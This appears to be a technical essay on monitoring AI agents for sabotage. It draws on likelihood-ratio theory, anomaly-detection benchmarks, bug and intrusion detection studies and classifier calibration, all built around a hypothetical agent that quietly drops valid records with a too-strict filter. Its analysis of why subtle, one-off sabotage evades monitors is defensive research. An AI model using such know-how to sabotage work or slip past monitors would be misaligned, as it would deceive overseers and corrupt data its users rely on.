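The inequality holds for a surprise score, a prompted judge, a classifier trained on a million labelled cases and a person reading the transcript, even if they make some decisions at random. Bates and Tecchio prove that the best detector reaches the limit at some threshold. They also show that if the distance is 0.7, one can pair honest sessions with sabotaged ones so that the two transcripts are identical in 30% of pairs, which is the highest share any pairing can give.

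For the filter, the distance is 0.99 when honest agents use it 1% of the time and 0.70 when they use it 30% of the time. In the second case, the inequality is exact only at a false-positive rate of 30%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it allows a recall of 71%, but the best attainable recall is 3.3%. At low false-positive rates, the budget argument usually gives a more informative limit: recall cannot exceed the false-positive rate times the highest likelihood ratio of any transcript.

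AUROC can hide the problem. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of methods for detecting machine-written text, reports a bound by Sadasivan and colleagues. With V for the total variation distance,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2.

For the filter that honest agents use 30% of the time, the AUROC bound is 0.955. The likelihood-ratio detector reaches only 0.85 here, although *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) describes it as reaching the bound for any two sources. An AUROC of 0.85 would look respectable in a published comparison of monitors, but at a 1% false-positive rate this detector misses 29 of every 30 sabotaged sessions.

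The same thing happens with graded evidence. Suppose an operator takes one measurement of each session, honest measurements follow a bell curve, and sabotage shifts the curve upwards without changing its shape. Bates and Tecchio give the total variation distances in the table, and the other two columns follow from the same curves.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Total variation distance | Best recall at 1% false positives | Best AUROC |
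|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.3% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 9% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 75% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 99.6% | above 0.999 |

### Sabotage that happens more than once

Repeated sabotage is much easier to detect. If a saboteur uses the stricter filter in every load, and honest agents choose it independently 30% of the time, an operator who flags only the agents that used it every time keeps recall at 100%. The false-positive rate falls from 30% for one load to 9% for two, 2.7% for three and 0.8% for four.

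Stein's lemma generalises this. At a fixed recall, the lowest possible false-positive rate shrinks roughly like exp(−n × D), where n is the number of independent acts observed. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of sabotage from honest work, which is the average log-likelihood ratio per act when the agent is a saboteur. For the filter, D is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. If saboteurs used the filter 40% of the time instead of always, D would be only 0.023 nats. The operator would then need more than a hundred acts to reach 50% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and nearly three hundred to reach 90%.

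If an agent corrupts only one load, the operator has only one act to observe, and the lemma guarantees almost nothing because it describes long runs. A long transcript doesn't help. If the agent works honestly apart from the filter, the other 1,999 tokens are as probable under sabotage as under honest work, so each multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.

The acts also have to be independent. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, and uses this to argue that machine-written text is detectable in principle. But an honest agent that writes the strict filter once may well copy it into the next three loads. If every honest agent did that, four loads would provide no more information than one, and the false-positive rate would stay at 30%.

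### More evidence moves the limit

All these limits apply to a particular set of observations. Giving the monitor additional observations can raise the total variation distance but never lower it, because a detector can ignore the extra information. Summarising a transcript before the monitor reads it can only lower the distance or leave it unchanged.

In the pipeline, 30% of honest sessions use the stricter filter, but in most of them it suits the data source and removes no valid records. Suppose an operator runs the code on a sample of records known to be valid and counts how many remain. If every sabotaged session loses some of these records but only 1% of honest sessions do, the best recall at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 3.3% to 100%, even though the monitor is no better at reading code. However, someone has to know which records are valid, and that may cost more than running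 the monitor.

The 1% of honest sessions that lose records do so by mistake, and running the code cannot distinguish these mistakes from sabotage, because identical filters drop the same records. This may not matter to an operator who only wants correct data, since the mistakes need fixing too. But finding out whether an agent is a saboteur requires evidence about why it wrote the filter, and the agent's written reasoning may provide some. Suppose that the reasoning contains an explicit plan to lose records in half of the sabotaged sessions and in none of the honest ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best recall is then 10% with the test run alone and 55% with the reasoning added, a gain that depends entirely on how often the reasoning contains the plan.

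### Stand-ins for the missing half

Nobody has an exact p₁ for real anomalies, so researchers have used substitutes. Zhang and Wischik argue that many methods invented to fix the house-number failure are likelihood ratios with different guesses at p₁. The correction for image complexity in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* is one example, because a file compressor implicitly assigns higher probability to images it can store in fewer bits.

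*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) needed no outside data. It divided an input into background, which looks much the same everywhere, and content specific to the training data. To model the background alone, Ren, Liu and colleagues randomly replaced typically 10 to 20% of the characters or pixels in the training data and trained a second copy of the model on the altered version. Dividing one model's probability for an input by the other's largely cancelled the background. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that, on average, this division also cancels the entropy of the incoming data.

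In their main test, they trained a model on DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tried to recognise fragments from classes discovered after 2016. The plain likelihood largely followed the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which is a poor indicator of whether its class is new. The ratio removed most of this effect, but its AUROC of 0.755 is still weak. New classes that were genetically closer to the known ones were harder to detect.

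In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) scored images by the ratio of their likelihoods under two models, one trained on the normal images and the other on a large, varied collection from the web. Glow models trained on different collections ranked images by likelihood almost identically, with correlations above 0.96, because most of the likelihood came from features that all natural images share, such as smooth patches of colour. The ratio removed this common part, and on average it worked best when both models had the same design. For detecting house numbers, the AUROC was 0.939 with two Glow models, but 0.166 with a Glow model of CIFAR-10 and a PixelCNN++ model of general images. Swapping the two designs raised it to 0.948.

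Outlier exposure introduces the alternative during training. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tuned a trained model to give lower likelihoods to a varied set of outside examples, which did not include the anomalies used in the later test. The table compares these methods with a surprise score from the same kind of model.

| Source | Normal data | Anomalies | AUROC, surprise score | AUROC, with an alternative |
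|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Ren and colleagues | Known bacteria | Newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.088 | 0.939 |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.158 | 0.758 |
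| Hendrycks and colleagues | Penn Treebank, by word | Other collections of text | 0.812 | 0.992 |

CIFAR-100 is the case most like subtle sabotage because it contains the same sort of small colour photographs as CIFAR-10, but of different objects. The ratio did little better than guessing on it. When Schirrmeister and colleagues also trained the normal model to give low likelihoods to the general images, the AUROC rose to 0.845.

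The choice of outside examples mattered a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to normal images, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. In their text experiments, outliers processed to resemble the normal data worked significantly better than unprocessed ones, which the network could detect from superficial differences. This suggests that training a monitor on examples of agents deleting tables and leaving taunting messages would prepare it poorly to catch subtle sabotage, such as a filter that is slightly too strict.

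### Using the pretrained model as the alternative

With language models, the same idea takes little extra work. A company that fine-tunes a pretrained model, or trains it further on the company's own material, ends up with a model of its normal text and a model of text in general. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divided the pretrained model's probability by the fine-tuned model's and flagged high values. They used Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

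| Normal text | Anomalies | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Requests of two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Ordinary Enron email | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The 0.008 is less dramatic than it looks, because the newsgroup posts are much longer than the reviews and a longer text nearly always has a lower total probability. Averaging per token would probably have removed much of the failure. The Enron result is more impressive because the ratio separated spam from ordinary email with no spam in the training data.

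The last row shows what happens when the stand-in is wrong, a case the Neyman–Pearson lemma's guarantee doesn't cover. Text-message spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages are improbable as general language too, and dividing by the pretrained model's probability hid the anomaly. The larger Llama model did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.810. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the stand-in on spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000. The ratio also failed on short questions put to a model fine-tuned for mathematics. With maths problems as normal data and general yes-or-no questions as anomalies, its AUROC was 0.13 when computed on the questions alone.

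### Does one model already hold both halves?

The pretrained model represents text in general, so it describes sabotage poorly. Suppose it gives the stricter comparison sign in the pipeline's filter a probability of 0.05, while a model fine-tuned on honest sessions gives it 0.03. The sign then adds only 0.5 nats to the log-likelihood ratio. An honest repair script written in a style unusual for the company could easily add more than that over its hundreds of tokens. This ratio would mainly find sessions that differ from the company's usual work.

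A broadly trained model can, however, take into account a description of the agent. If a transcript follows a statement that the agent intends to lose records without anyone noticing, the model's probabilities for the agent's next steps should change. An operator could in principle compute the transcript's probability after that description and again after a description of an honest agent, then divide the first by the second. The odd file names in a repair would be about as improbable in both cases and would cancel. If the stricter sign had a probability of 0.5 after the first description and 0.03 after the second, it would multiply the ratio by about 17. A model prompted to judge whether a transcript shows sabotage may do something equivalent, since by Bayes' rule a good answer depends on the same ratio.

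So likelihood training does not in itself prevent a model from being a good detector. A model trained on enough text about both honest and dishonest work could learn what each looks like. Even if it underestimates rare events, as premise 2 says, this need not matter much. If a model underestimates the rate of sabotage by a factor of ten, its odds of sabotage are ten times too low for every session, but the sessions stay in the same order, and a lower threshold would correct the error. The ranking suffers when the model is wrong about the form that sabotage takes, for example because nearly all the sabotage in its training text involved deleted tables and taunting messages, and hardly any involved a filter.

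## Surprise scores tested on buggy code and attack logs

A surprise score works only where harmful events are improbable. Researchers have tested this condition on two kinds of text that resemble an agent's transcript. Software engineers have scored lines of code to find bugs, and security researchers have scored computer log entries to find intrusions.

### Bugs in ten Java projects

Code is repetitive enough that a language model can predict much of it, a property software engineers call naturalness. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) tested whether lines that are hard to predict are also more often wrong. They collected 38,003 changes from ten open-source Java projects, including Elasticsearch and Derby, and classified 8,296 of them as bug fixes because their descriptions contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "fault". They counted the lines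 that a fix deleted or altered as buggy, which gave 88,058 buggy lines, compared with 58 million lines that stayed the same.

They scored the lines with an n-gram model, which estimates a token's probability by counting how often it followed the same few tokens in other code. Their model combined counts from the project's other files with counts from the file being scored, because programmers reuse names and phrases within a file. It predicted each token both from the tokens before it and from those after it. A line's score was the average surprise of its tokens, in bits.

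Buggy lines scored higher, by an average of 1.67 to 1.80 bits for fixes that removed one or two lines. The average gap was 0.80 to 0.84 bits for all fixes, which removed up to 30 lines, perhaps because larger fixes also change lines that had nothing wrong with them. Fixing a bug usually lowered the score. Results were similar for three C and C++ projects.

These gaps are small compared with the spread of scores among ordinary lines, at 0.56 standard deviations for the small fixes and 0.26 for all fixes. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC would be about 0.65 for the small fixes and 0.57 for all fixes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall would be about 4% and 2%, respectively.

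Individual cases show why the score works only sometimes. In the network library Netty, a programmer called setSuccess instead of trySuccess. The same file had already used trySuccess three times, so the mistake scored 5.96 bits and the correction only 1.34. In another case, a programmer copied a line and forgot to change maxChunkSize to maxHeaderSize. The copied line scored low because it was familiar, and the correction raised the score by 5.75 bits. The score also flagged a harmless line because the line wrote to a log in a way that was new to the project.

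Ray and colleagues then considered a programmer who has time to read only part of the code. They ranked the lines by surprise and plotted the share of bugs found against the share of lines read. Over the first 5% of lines, the area under this curve was 17% larger than for lines picked at random, which is roughly equivalent to finding just under 6% of the bugs in 5% of the code. Over the first 20% of lines, the ranking was nearly twice as good as random.

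One problem was that surprise depends on the kind of line. Declarations full of new names scored high and the openings of loops scored low, whether or not they contained a bug. Ray and colleagues therefore compared each line with others of its kind, and gave more weight to the kinds that had contained more bugs in the past. With both adjustments, the ranking was more than twice as good as random over the first 5% of lines. But the second adjustment uses labelled bugs, so the improved score includes some information about what bugs look like, which moves it slightly closer to a likelihood ratio.

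On bugs reported after release in five Apache projects, this adjusted score did about as well as PMD and FindBugs, two static bug finders, which search code for known kinds of mistake without running it. Results varied a lot from one release to another. The best average came from keeping the bug finder's own priority levels and using surprise to order the warnings within each level.

### Do better language models help?

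An n-gram model uses only a few neighbouring tokens, so a better model might have given a stronger result. In *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lanchantin and Gao (2018) tried an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from much earlier in the text. They tested it on more than 10,000 buggy lines from Elasticsearch and the same number of other lines. The average score was 1.65 for the buggy lines and 1.59 for the others, and the AUROC was only slightly higher than the n-gram model's.

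*CODEBERT-NT* (Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) used CodeBERT, a model Microsoft had trained on more than six million projects. The researchers hid one token at a time, recorded the probability CodeBERT gave its best guess, and ranked lines by their lowest such probability. On 2,253 buggy versions of 40 Java projects, this ranking placed the first buggy line higher than a random order did in about 61% of comparisons, and higher than an n-gram model trained on the project itself did in 52%.

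A large language model that has learned to predict code well has also learned to predict common mistakes. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) examined Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, on bugs confined to a single statement. Codex assigned almost the same likelihood to the bugs and their corrections, and a higher likelihood to both than to other code it produced.

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) looked at why in *Model See, Model Do?*, using 16,899 pairs of a bug and its fix from the same collection. They checked whether each version appeared in the public code the models were trained on, then compared the two versions by perplexity and the probability of the least likely token. The table gives their results for StarCoder2-7B, an open code model.

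| Versions found in the training data | Fix preferred, by perplexity | Fix preferred, by least likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57% | 76% |
| Both | 51% | 73% |
| Only the fix | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 44% | 78% |

Guessing would give 50%, so perplexity was close to useless when the model had seen both versions or neither, and it favoured the bug when the model had seen only the bug. The score of the least likely token was a much better guide because it isn't averaged with the scores of other tokens. When the bug was a wrong operator, as in the pipeline's too-strict filter, the models strongly preferred the fix by either measure, whichever version they had seen.

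Comparing two versions of code that differ only in a bug is still much easier than monitoring, because a transcript also contains many tokens that are improbable for innocent reasons. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) found extreme spikes in surprise at names, constants, separators and places where the tokenizer split the text oddly.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) used likelihood to locate the suspect line in a program, with about 82% accuracy on one set of programs and 53% on another. Every program contained a suspect line, so the test didn't measure whether likelihood can show that a program has one.

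Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, tested three models on 395 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs. The faulty line was among the five most surprising lines for 116 bugs with InCoder, 55 with StarCoder and 41 with Code Llama. A simple method based on which tests pass and fail ranked the faulty line in its top five for 94 bugs. Reordering that method's six most suspicious lines by InCoder's surprise raised the number to 141. Yang and colleagues concluded that surprise alone is "only somewhat useful" but complements other tools well.

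InCoder was the smallest of the three models, yet it found more than twice as many bugs as StarCoder, which has more than twice as many parameters. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw little difference between versions of StarCoder2 with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so much larger ones might still do better. But size alone may not be enough. Yang and colleagues argue against treating predictable code as correct, because a subtly wrong solution spread over several readable lines can have lower surprise per token than a correct solution squeezed into one difficult line.

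Their most encouraging result came from telling correct repairs apart from plausible wrong ones. For each of 197 bugs, they had a set of attempted repairs that all passed the project's tests, exactly one of which was correct. They chose the repair that lowered the code's surprise the most. This was the correct one for 127 bugs, compared with 85 for Shibboleth, a tool built for this purpose. Here too, the method compares alternative versions of the same code, so the surprise of the surrounding code cancels out. A monitor usually can't make this comparison because it has only the version that the agent wrote.

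Memorisation may also have helped. Defects4J is old and public, and *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) found that models usually predict its code better than code from new Java projects. For Code Llama 7B, the average loss was 0.44 on Defects4J and 0.77 on the new projects. If a model's training data included the corrected line, the buggy one will get a higher surprise score for that reason alone.

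### Security vulnerabilities

Many vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker can exploit) go unnoticed for years, so they are arguably closer to subtle sabotage than the average bug. In *ANVIL*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed one line at a time from C and C++ programs, had Code Llama 13B fill the gap, and scored the original line by how badly the model predicted it. On 256 vulnerable lines and 256 others, surprise alone gave an AUROC between 0.518 and 0.604, depending on how much of the surrounding code the model received.

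They illustrate the weakness with an example that closely resembles the pipeline's filter. A line reads "if(a>=0)" where the model would have written "if(a>0)". The average loss is low because only one character differs, but that character may let a program read memory that it shouldn't. They added three components to the score: whether the model reproduced the line exactly, how its probability was spread over possible first tokens, and how complex the line was. They also gave the model the whole block of code around the line. With these changes, the AUROC rose to 0.663.

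On a second collection, from more than 700 projects, the combined score reached 0.618. Three detectors that other researchers had trained on labelled vulnerabilities scored between 0.496 and 0.518 when tested there on projects outside their training data. The combined score was slightly higher, at 0.686, on vulnerabilities published after Code Llama's training ended, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

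Wang, Liu and colleagues say that false alarms may make the method impractical on its own. They found it more useful alongside fuzzers, programs that run software on altered inputs until something breaks. When they kept only the starting inputs that reached highly surprising lines, the fuzzers found an average of 39.6 bugs in 24 hours instead of 36.2. The fuzzers also found two previously unreported vulnerabilities. Even a weak hint can help a fuzzer, because the fuzzer runs the code and checks whether anything goes wrong.

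### Intrusions in computer logs

The results for logs are much stronger. An "advanced persistent threat" is an intrusion in which the attackers stay in a network for a long time and leave a few log entries among a great many harmless ones. ATLAS, a public benchmark, contains logs from ten staged attacks of this kind, six on several computers (M1 to M6) and four on a single computer (S1 to S4). The entries come from Windows, the Firefox browser and the system that looks up internet addresses. About 5.7% of the 3.2 million entries are malicious, a far larger share than the 0.01% of sessions that are sabotaged in the pipeline.

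In *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) built a detector called CAPTAIN that applies a surprise score to these logs. A small encoder model first condenses the current entry and the recent ones into a few vectors. A connecting module passes these to Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which computes the perplexity of the current entry. A filter then replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and the operator flags entries above a threshold. Otsu and colleagues trained the system only on benign entries and always tested it on an attack whose logs they had left out of the training data.

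Otsu and colleagues compared it with AIRTAG, an earlier detector that compresses each entry into 128 numbers and draws a boundary around the benign ones. When they tried to reproduce AIRTAG's published results, they found that the correct answers had leaked into its data. The software that prepares ATLAS ends every entry with a label, a plus sign for malicious or a minus sign for benign, and AIRTAG's training and test files still contained the plus signs. The labels also affected a filter meant to remove false alarms, which treated any entry containing certain common terms as harmless. One of those terms was "-LA-", a code for Windows entries with the benign label attached. Once they removed the labels, the filter's recall at its standard setting fell below 30% on all four single-computer logs.

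Another problem was that AIRTAG's language model had trained on malicious entries as well as benign ones, and that the same malicious file names and addresses occur in all ten logs. Otsu and colleagues changed these names in the training data, removed the labels and dropped the filter before their comparison.

On lightly processed logs, CAPTAIN's average AUROC was 0.929 and AIRTAG's was 0.684. These averages overstate both systems' performance because they include inverted values. On S2, CAPTAIN's actual AUROC was 0.254, meaning that it scored the benign entry as more anomalous than the malicious one in about three pairs out of four. Otsu and colleagues reported this as 0.746, marked with a star, reasoning that reversing the rule would have worked better than guessing. But an operator would need labelled attacks to know that the rule should be reversed on S2, and reversing it on every log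 would ruin the results on the other nine. With the actual values restored, CAPTAIN's average is 0.880 and AIRTAG's is 0.638.

The reversal came from harmless entries that were absent from the model's training data. More than half of the 419,412 entries in S2 belong to three benign types that hardly occur in the other single-computer logs. Notices of changes to audit policy, for example, appear 146,629 times in S2 and at most 77 times in any of the others. Many of the unfamiliar entries also contain random-looking strings, such as the names of deleted files, which raise the score further. A company that updates its software or changes what it records could get many false alarms for the same reason. Otsu and colleagues acknowledge that an anomaly is not necessarily an attack.

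The format of the logs also mattered. ATLAS also has a curated version that keeps only selected fields from each entry. The table uses actual values throughout.

| Format of the logs | AIRTAG, average AUROC | CAPTAIN, average AUROC | CAPTAIN, S2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, at most 32 tokens per entry | 0.958 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Curated, at most 64 tokens per entry | 0.779 | 0.961 | 0.793 |
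| Lightly processed, at most 512 tokens per entry | 0.638 | 0.880 | 0.254 |

CAPTAIN's performance on the same attack therefore ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, depending on how the events were described. This is a practical example of Le Lan and Dinh's objection that the choice of description can determine what looks anomalous.

Smoothing accounts for a good part of CAPTAIN's success, raising the reported average from 0.889 to 0.929. It helps because malicious entries in ATLAS come in long runs. The rates at which the logs switch between benign and malicious imply an average run of roughly 20 to 130 entries, depending on the log. Averaging each score with its neighbours removes much of the random variation while keeping scores within a run elevated. If an agent made only one harmful edit in a long honest session, smoothing would dilute that edit's score.

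### How ordinary the harmful events looked

The attacks in ATLAS were also easy to recognise. Otsu and colleagues point out that three strings, one of which is "payload.exe", identify the malicious entries in every log. By their counts, "payload.exe" appears in about 176,000 entries and about 182,000 entries are malicious, so a text search for that name would find nearly all of them. CAPTAIN found them without being given the name, and this ability is the main attraction of a surprise score. But a program name that never occurs in normal work is the sort of thing such a score should catch. Malicious entries that contained only familiar names would be a much harder test, and ATLAS has very few that could qualify.

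*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) reports that code also becomes less natural when attackers alter it to poison a code model's training data, and it uses this change to detect the poisoned examples. However, a poisoned example has to contain something distinctive enough for a model to learn from. Sabotage such as a too-strict filter in a data pipeline doesn't need a distinctive feature, because it only has to drop some records.

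The bugs were less conspicuous than the attacks, since most had survived in working software until somebody found them. But nobody had chosen them for looking ordinary, and the data include only bugs that programmers eventually noticed. Ray and colleagues accept that bugs that look normal enough to escape notice might score differently, although they see no particular reason to expect it.

The results on bugs suggest that if the saboteur's code were a random sample of honest programmers' mistakes, a surprise score in the pipeline would detect it as well as it detects accidental bugs. For single lines, that is an AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Sabotage that resembled the copied maxChunkSize line more than the mistaken setSuccess call would be harder to find than the average bug, but no test of code or logs described here measures how much harder.

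## How much training teaches a model about rare behaviour

Premise 2 of the argument is that a model trained on typical text represents rare behaviour poorly. If so, prompted judges would share this weakness with surprise scores, because they also rely on what the model learned in training. One way to test the premise is to estimate how much a model can lower its loss by learning about sabotage.

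### A bound on the incentive

Suppose a developer trains a model on agent transcripts, and a share π of them are sabotage. Let p be the distribution of honest transcripts and q the distribution of sabotaged ones. The training data then follow the mixture m = (1 − π)p + πq, and a model that matches m exactly has the lowest average loss. A model that has learned honest work perfectly but ignores sabotage gives each transcript its probability under p. Its average loss is higher by KL(m‖p), the divergence of the mixture from honest work. Divergence is convex, which means that a mixture is never further from p than its parts are on average. Therefore

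KL(m‖p) ≤ (1 − π) × KL(p‖p) + π × KL(q‖p) = π × KL(q‖p),

because the divergence of p from itself is zero.

This bound multiplies the frequency of sabotage by its divergence from honest work, which is smaller when the sabotage is subtler. If one session in 10,000 is sabotage and its divergence is 5 nats, learning about sabotage can lower the average loss by at most 0.0005 nats per session. A session of 10,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.3 nats per token has a total loss of 3,000 nats, which is six million times that reduction.

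The gain is even smaller for the pipeline's too-strict filter. Suppose every saboteur uses the filter and so do 1% of honest agents. The divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so the bound is 0.00046 nats. But a model that ignores sabotage already assigns the filter a probability of 1%, and the correct probability for the mixture of honest and sabotaged sessions is 1.0099%. Correcting this lowers the loss by about 0.0000005 nats per session, roughly a thousandth of the bound. Now suppose the saboteurs instead delete the whole table and leave a taunting message, in sessions that are just as rare but diverge from honest work by 100 nats. Learning about these sessions would lower the loss by at least 0.009 nats per session, about 18,000 times as much as learning about the filter.

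Even a model that had learned the mixture perfectly could not identify which sessions with the filter were sabotage, so collecting more unlabelled transcripts of this kind would not help a monitor.

All these figures come from assumed values of π and the divergence. They put an upper bound on what a model could gain, but they don't measure what any real model learns.

### Facts too rare to learn

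A small incentive could still be enough if training ran for long enough. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this with facts about invented people in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed short biographies into ordinary web text, trained models on the mixture, and checked whether they could complete sentences such as one giving a person's birthplace. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the text, with each person accounting for less than a millionth of it. Accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

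Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and the lowest total loss comes from using each unit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. Below some frequency, storing a fact lowers the loss less than a further improvement on web text would, so the best model of that size leaves the fact out entirely. Their theory predicts that

threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1),

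where M is the model's capacity and α describes how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. They estimated α at 0.283, which gives an exponent of 1.283, and measured an exponent of 1.152. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. If the pattern held from 70 million parameters to 70 billion, the threshold would fall nearly 3,000-fold. In three families of published models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the larger models also generally gave reliable answers about less popular subjects.

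This supports premise 2 for small models, and suggests that a model can learn almost nothing from rare material. But invented biographies are unusually hard to learn because nothing about one person helps to predict another. A filter that drops valid records, by contrast, resembles many common bugs, so a model can reuse what it has learned about those. Shared structure may not remove the threshold, though. Gu and colleagues found a similar jump when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line through two points, a task that requires a single general rule.

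In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured how accurately models estimate the probability of rare text. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they used a GPT-2 model to generate an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences. The new models underestimated the probability of sentences outside the training set, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. They also gave too much probability to ill-formed sentences. More training data reduced the underestimate but didn't remove it.

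On the training sentences, however, the error of a medium-sized GPT-2 model disappeared after about five passes through the data, even for rare sentences. The difficulty was with rare sentences it had not seen. In a monitor, such an error would raise the surprise score of any unusual session, honest or not. It would matter less for the too-strict filter, because its text is common.

### What a pretraining corpus contains

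The bound above applies to a model trained on the company's own sessions, where sabotage is one case in 10,000. Pretraining corpora are different because people write at length about bugs, fraud and sabotage. Suppose a corpus has ten billion documents and one in 10,000 describes deliberate damage (both figures are invented). The model then trains on a million such documents. Many of them use words and describe events that are rare in other text, so learning to predict them would lower the loss by far more than 5 nats per document.

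Unlike the raw transcripts, these documents also describe what went wrong. One example is the descriptions of code changes that Ray and colleagues used to find bug fixes. If a model trains on such descriptions alongside the code, they serve as labels. To predict the code that follows "fix filter that dropped valid rows", the model needs some representation of what such a filter looks like.

Written accounts of sabotage are less useful for the most subtle cases. People can only write about sabotage that someone discovered, so code from a saboteur who was never caught enters the corpus as ordinary code. A news story about a corrupted database may describe the motive and the damage without showing the line of code that caused the damage. A model could learn a lot about sabotage from such stories but see few examples of what it looks like in a transcript.

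Developers can raise the share of relevant text, but Gu and colleagues' results suggest that a small model learns less when that text is too varied. When they trained a model with 410 million parameters on 1.28 million biographies, its accuracy on them was near zero at any share of the text small enough to preserve its general ability. Accuracy rose to 40% when they kept only 56% of the biographies and repeated those more often, but it was still near zero when they kept 62.5%. In another experiment, they added condensed versions of real Wikipedia biographies, and the model learned up to 20 times as many facts. For a small monitor, a few kinds of sabotage repeated often might therefore be more useful than many kinds seen a few times each.

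### Classifiers trained on labels

A classifier trained on labelled transcripts doesn't have to predict their text, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Suppose that a share s of the transcripts that look a certain way are sabotage, and that the classifier gives each of them a probability g of being sabotage. Its average loss on them is

−s ln g − (1 − s) ln(1 − g),

which is lowest when g equals s. With enough data and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood therefore gives the true probability of sabotage, however small that is.

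In the pipeline, 0.01% of sessions are sabotage and the filter's likelihood ratio is 100, so the true probability of sabotage in a session with the filter is about 1%. A classifier that outputs this probability has learned everything there is to learn from the filter. It will never rate sabotage as the more likely explanation, but it still ranks every session with the filter above every session without it.

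Developers usually train on a much higher share of sabotage than they expect in use, because they have few cases and want to learn from all of them. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a standard correction for this. If t is the share of sabotage in the training data and π is the share in use, then

log-odds in use = classifier's log-odds − ln[t/(1 − t)] + ln[π/(1 − π)].

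An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of honest and sabotaged sessions gives a session with the filter a 99% probability of sabotage, or log-odds of 4.6. Correcting for a base rate of 0.01% subtracts 9.2 from the log-odds, leaving −4.6, or a probability of about 1% again. The correction is the same for every session, so it doesn't change their ranking.

The correction works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate for its training data, a condition that *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) emphasises. It also requires sabotage to look the same in training as in use, which *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) says is doubtful for rare classes because data are limited. In King and Zeng's example of how this can fail, a researcher compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy people from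 the whole country. The two groups differ in more than the disease, because the patients also sought medical care and got the right tests. Similarly, if a developer takes sabotaged transcripts from a laboratory exercise and honest ones from daily operations, the classifier may learn to detect signs of the laboratory setting instead of sabotage.

### Too few positive examples

Having few real cases is a harder problem than having a low base rate. King and Zeng studied logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted evidence to get log-odds. In one of their datasets, only 1,042 of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries were of pairs at war. They show that the wars are far more informative than the peaceful pairs, so researchers could discard nearly 300,000 peaceful pairs with little effect on the conclusions. If peaceful cases cost about as much to collect as wars, they rarely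 recommend collecting more than two to five peaceful cases per war.

Another million honest transcripts would do very little to help the classifier recognise sabotage. They are still worth keeping, because an operator can collect them with almost no effort and needs them to set a threshold at a very low false-positive rate, which depends on the strangest honest sessions.

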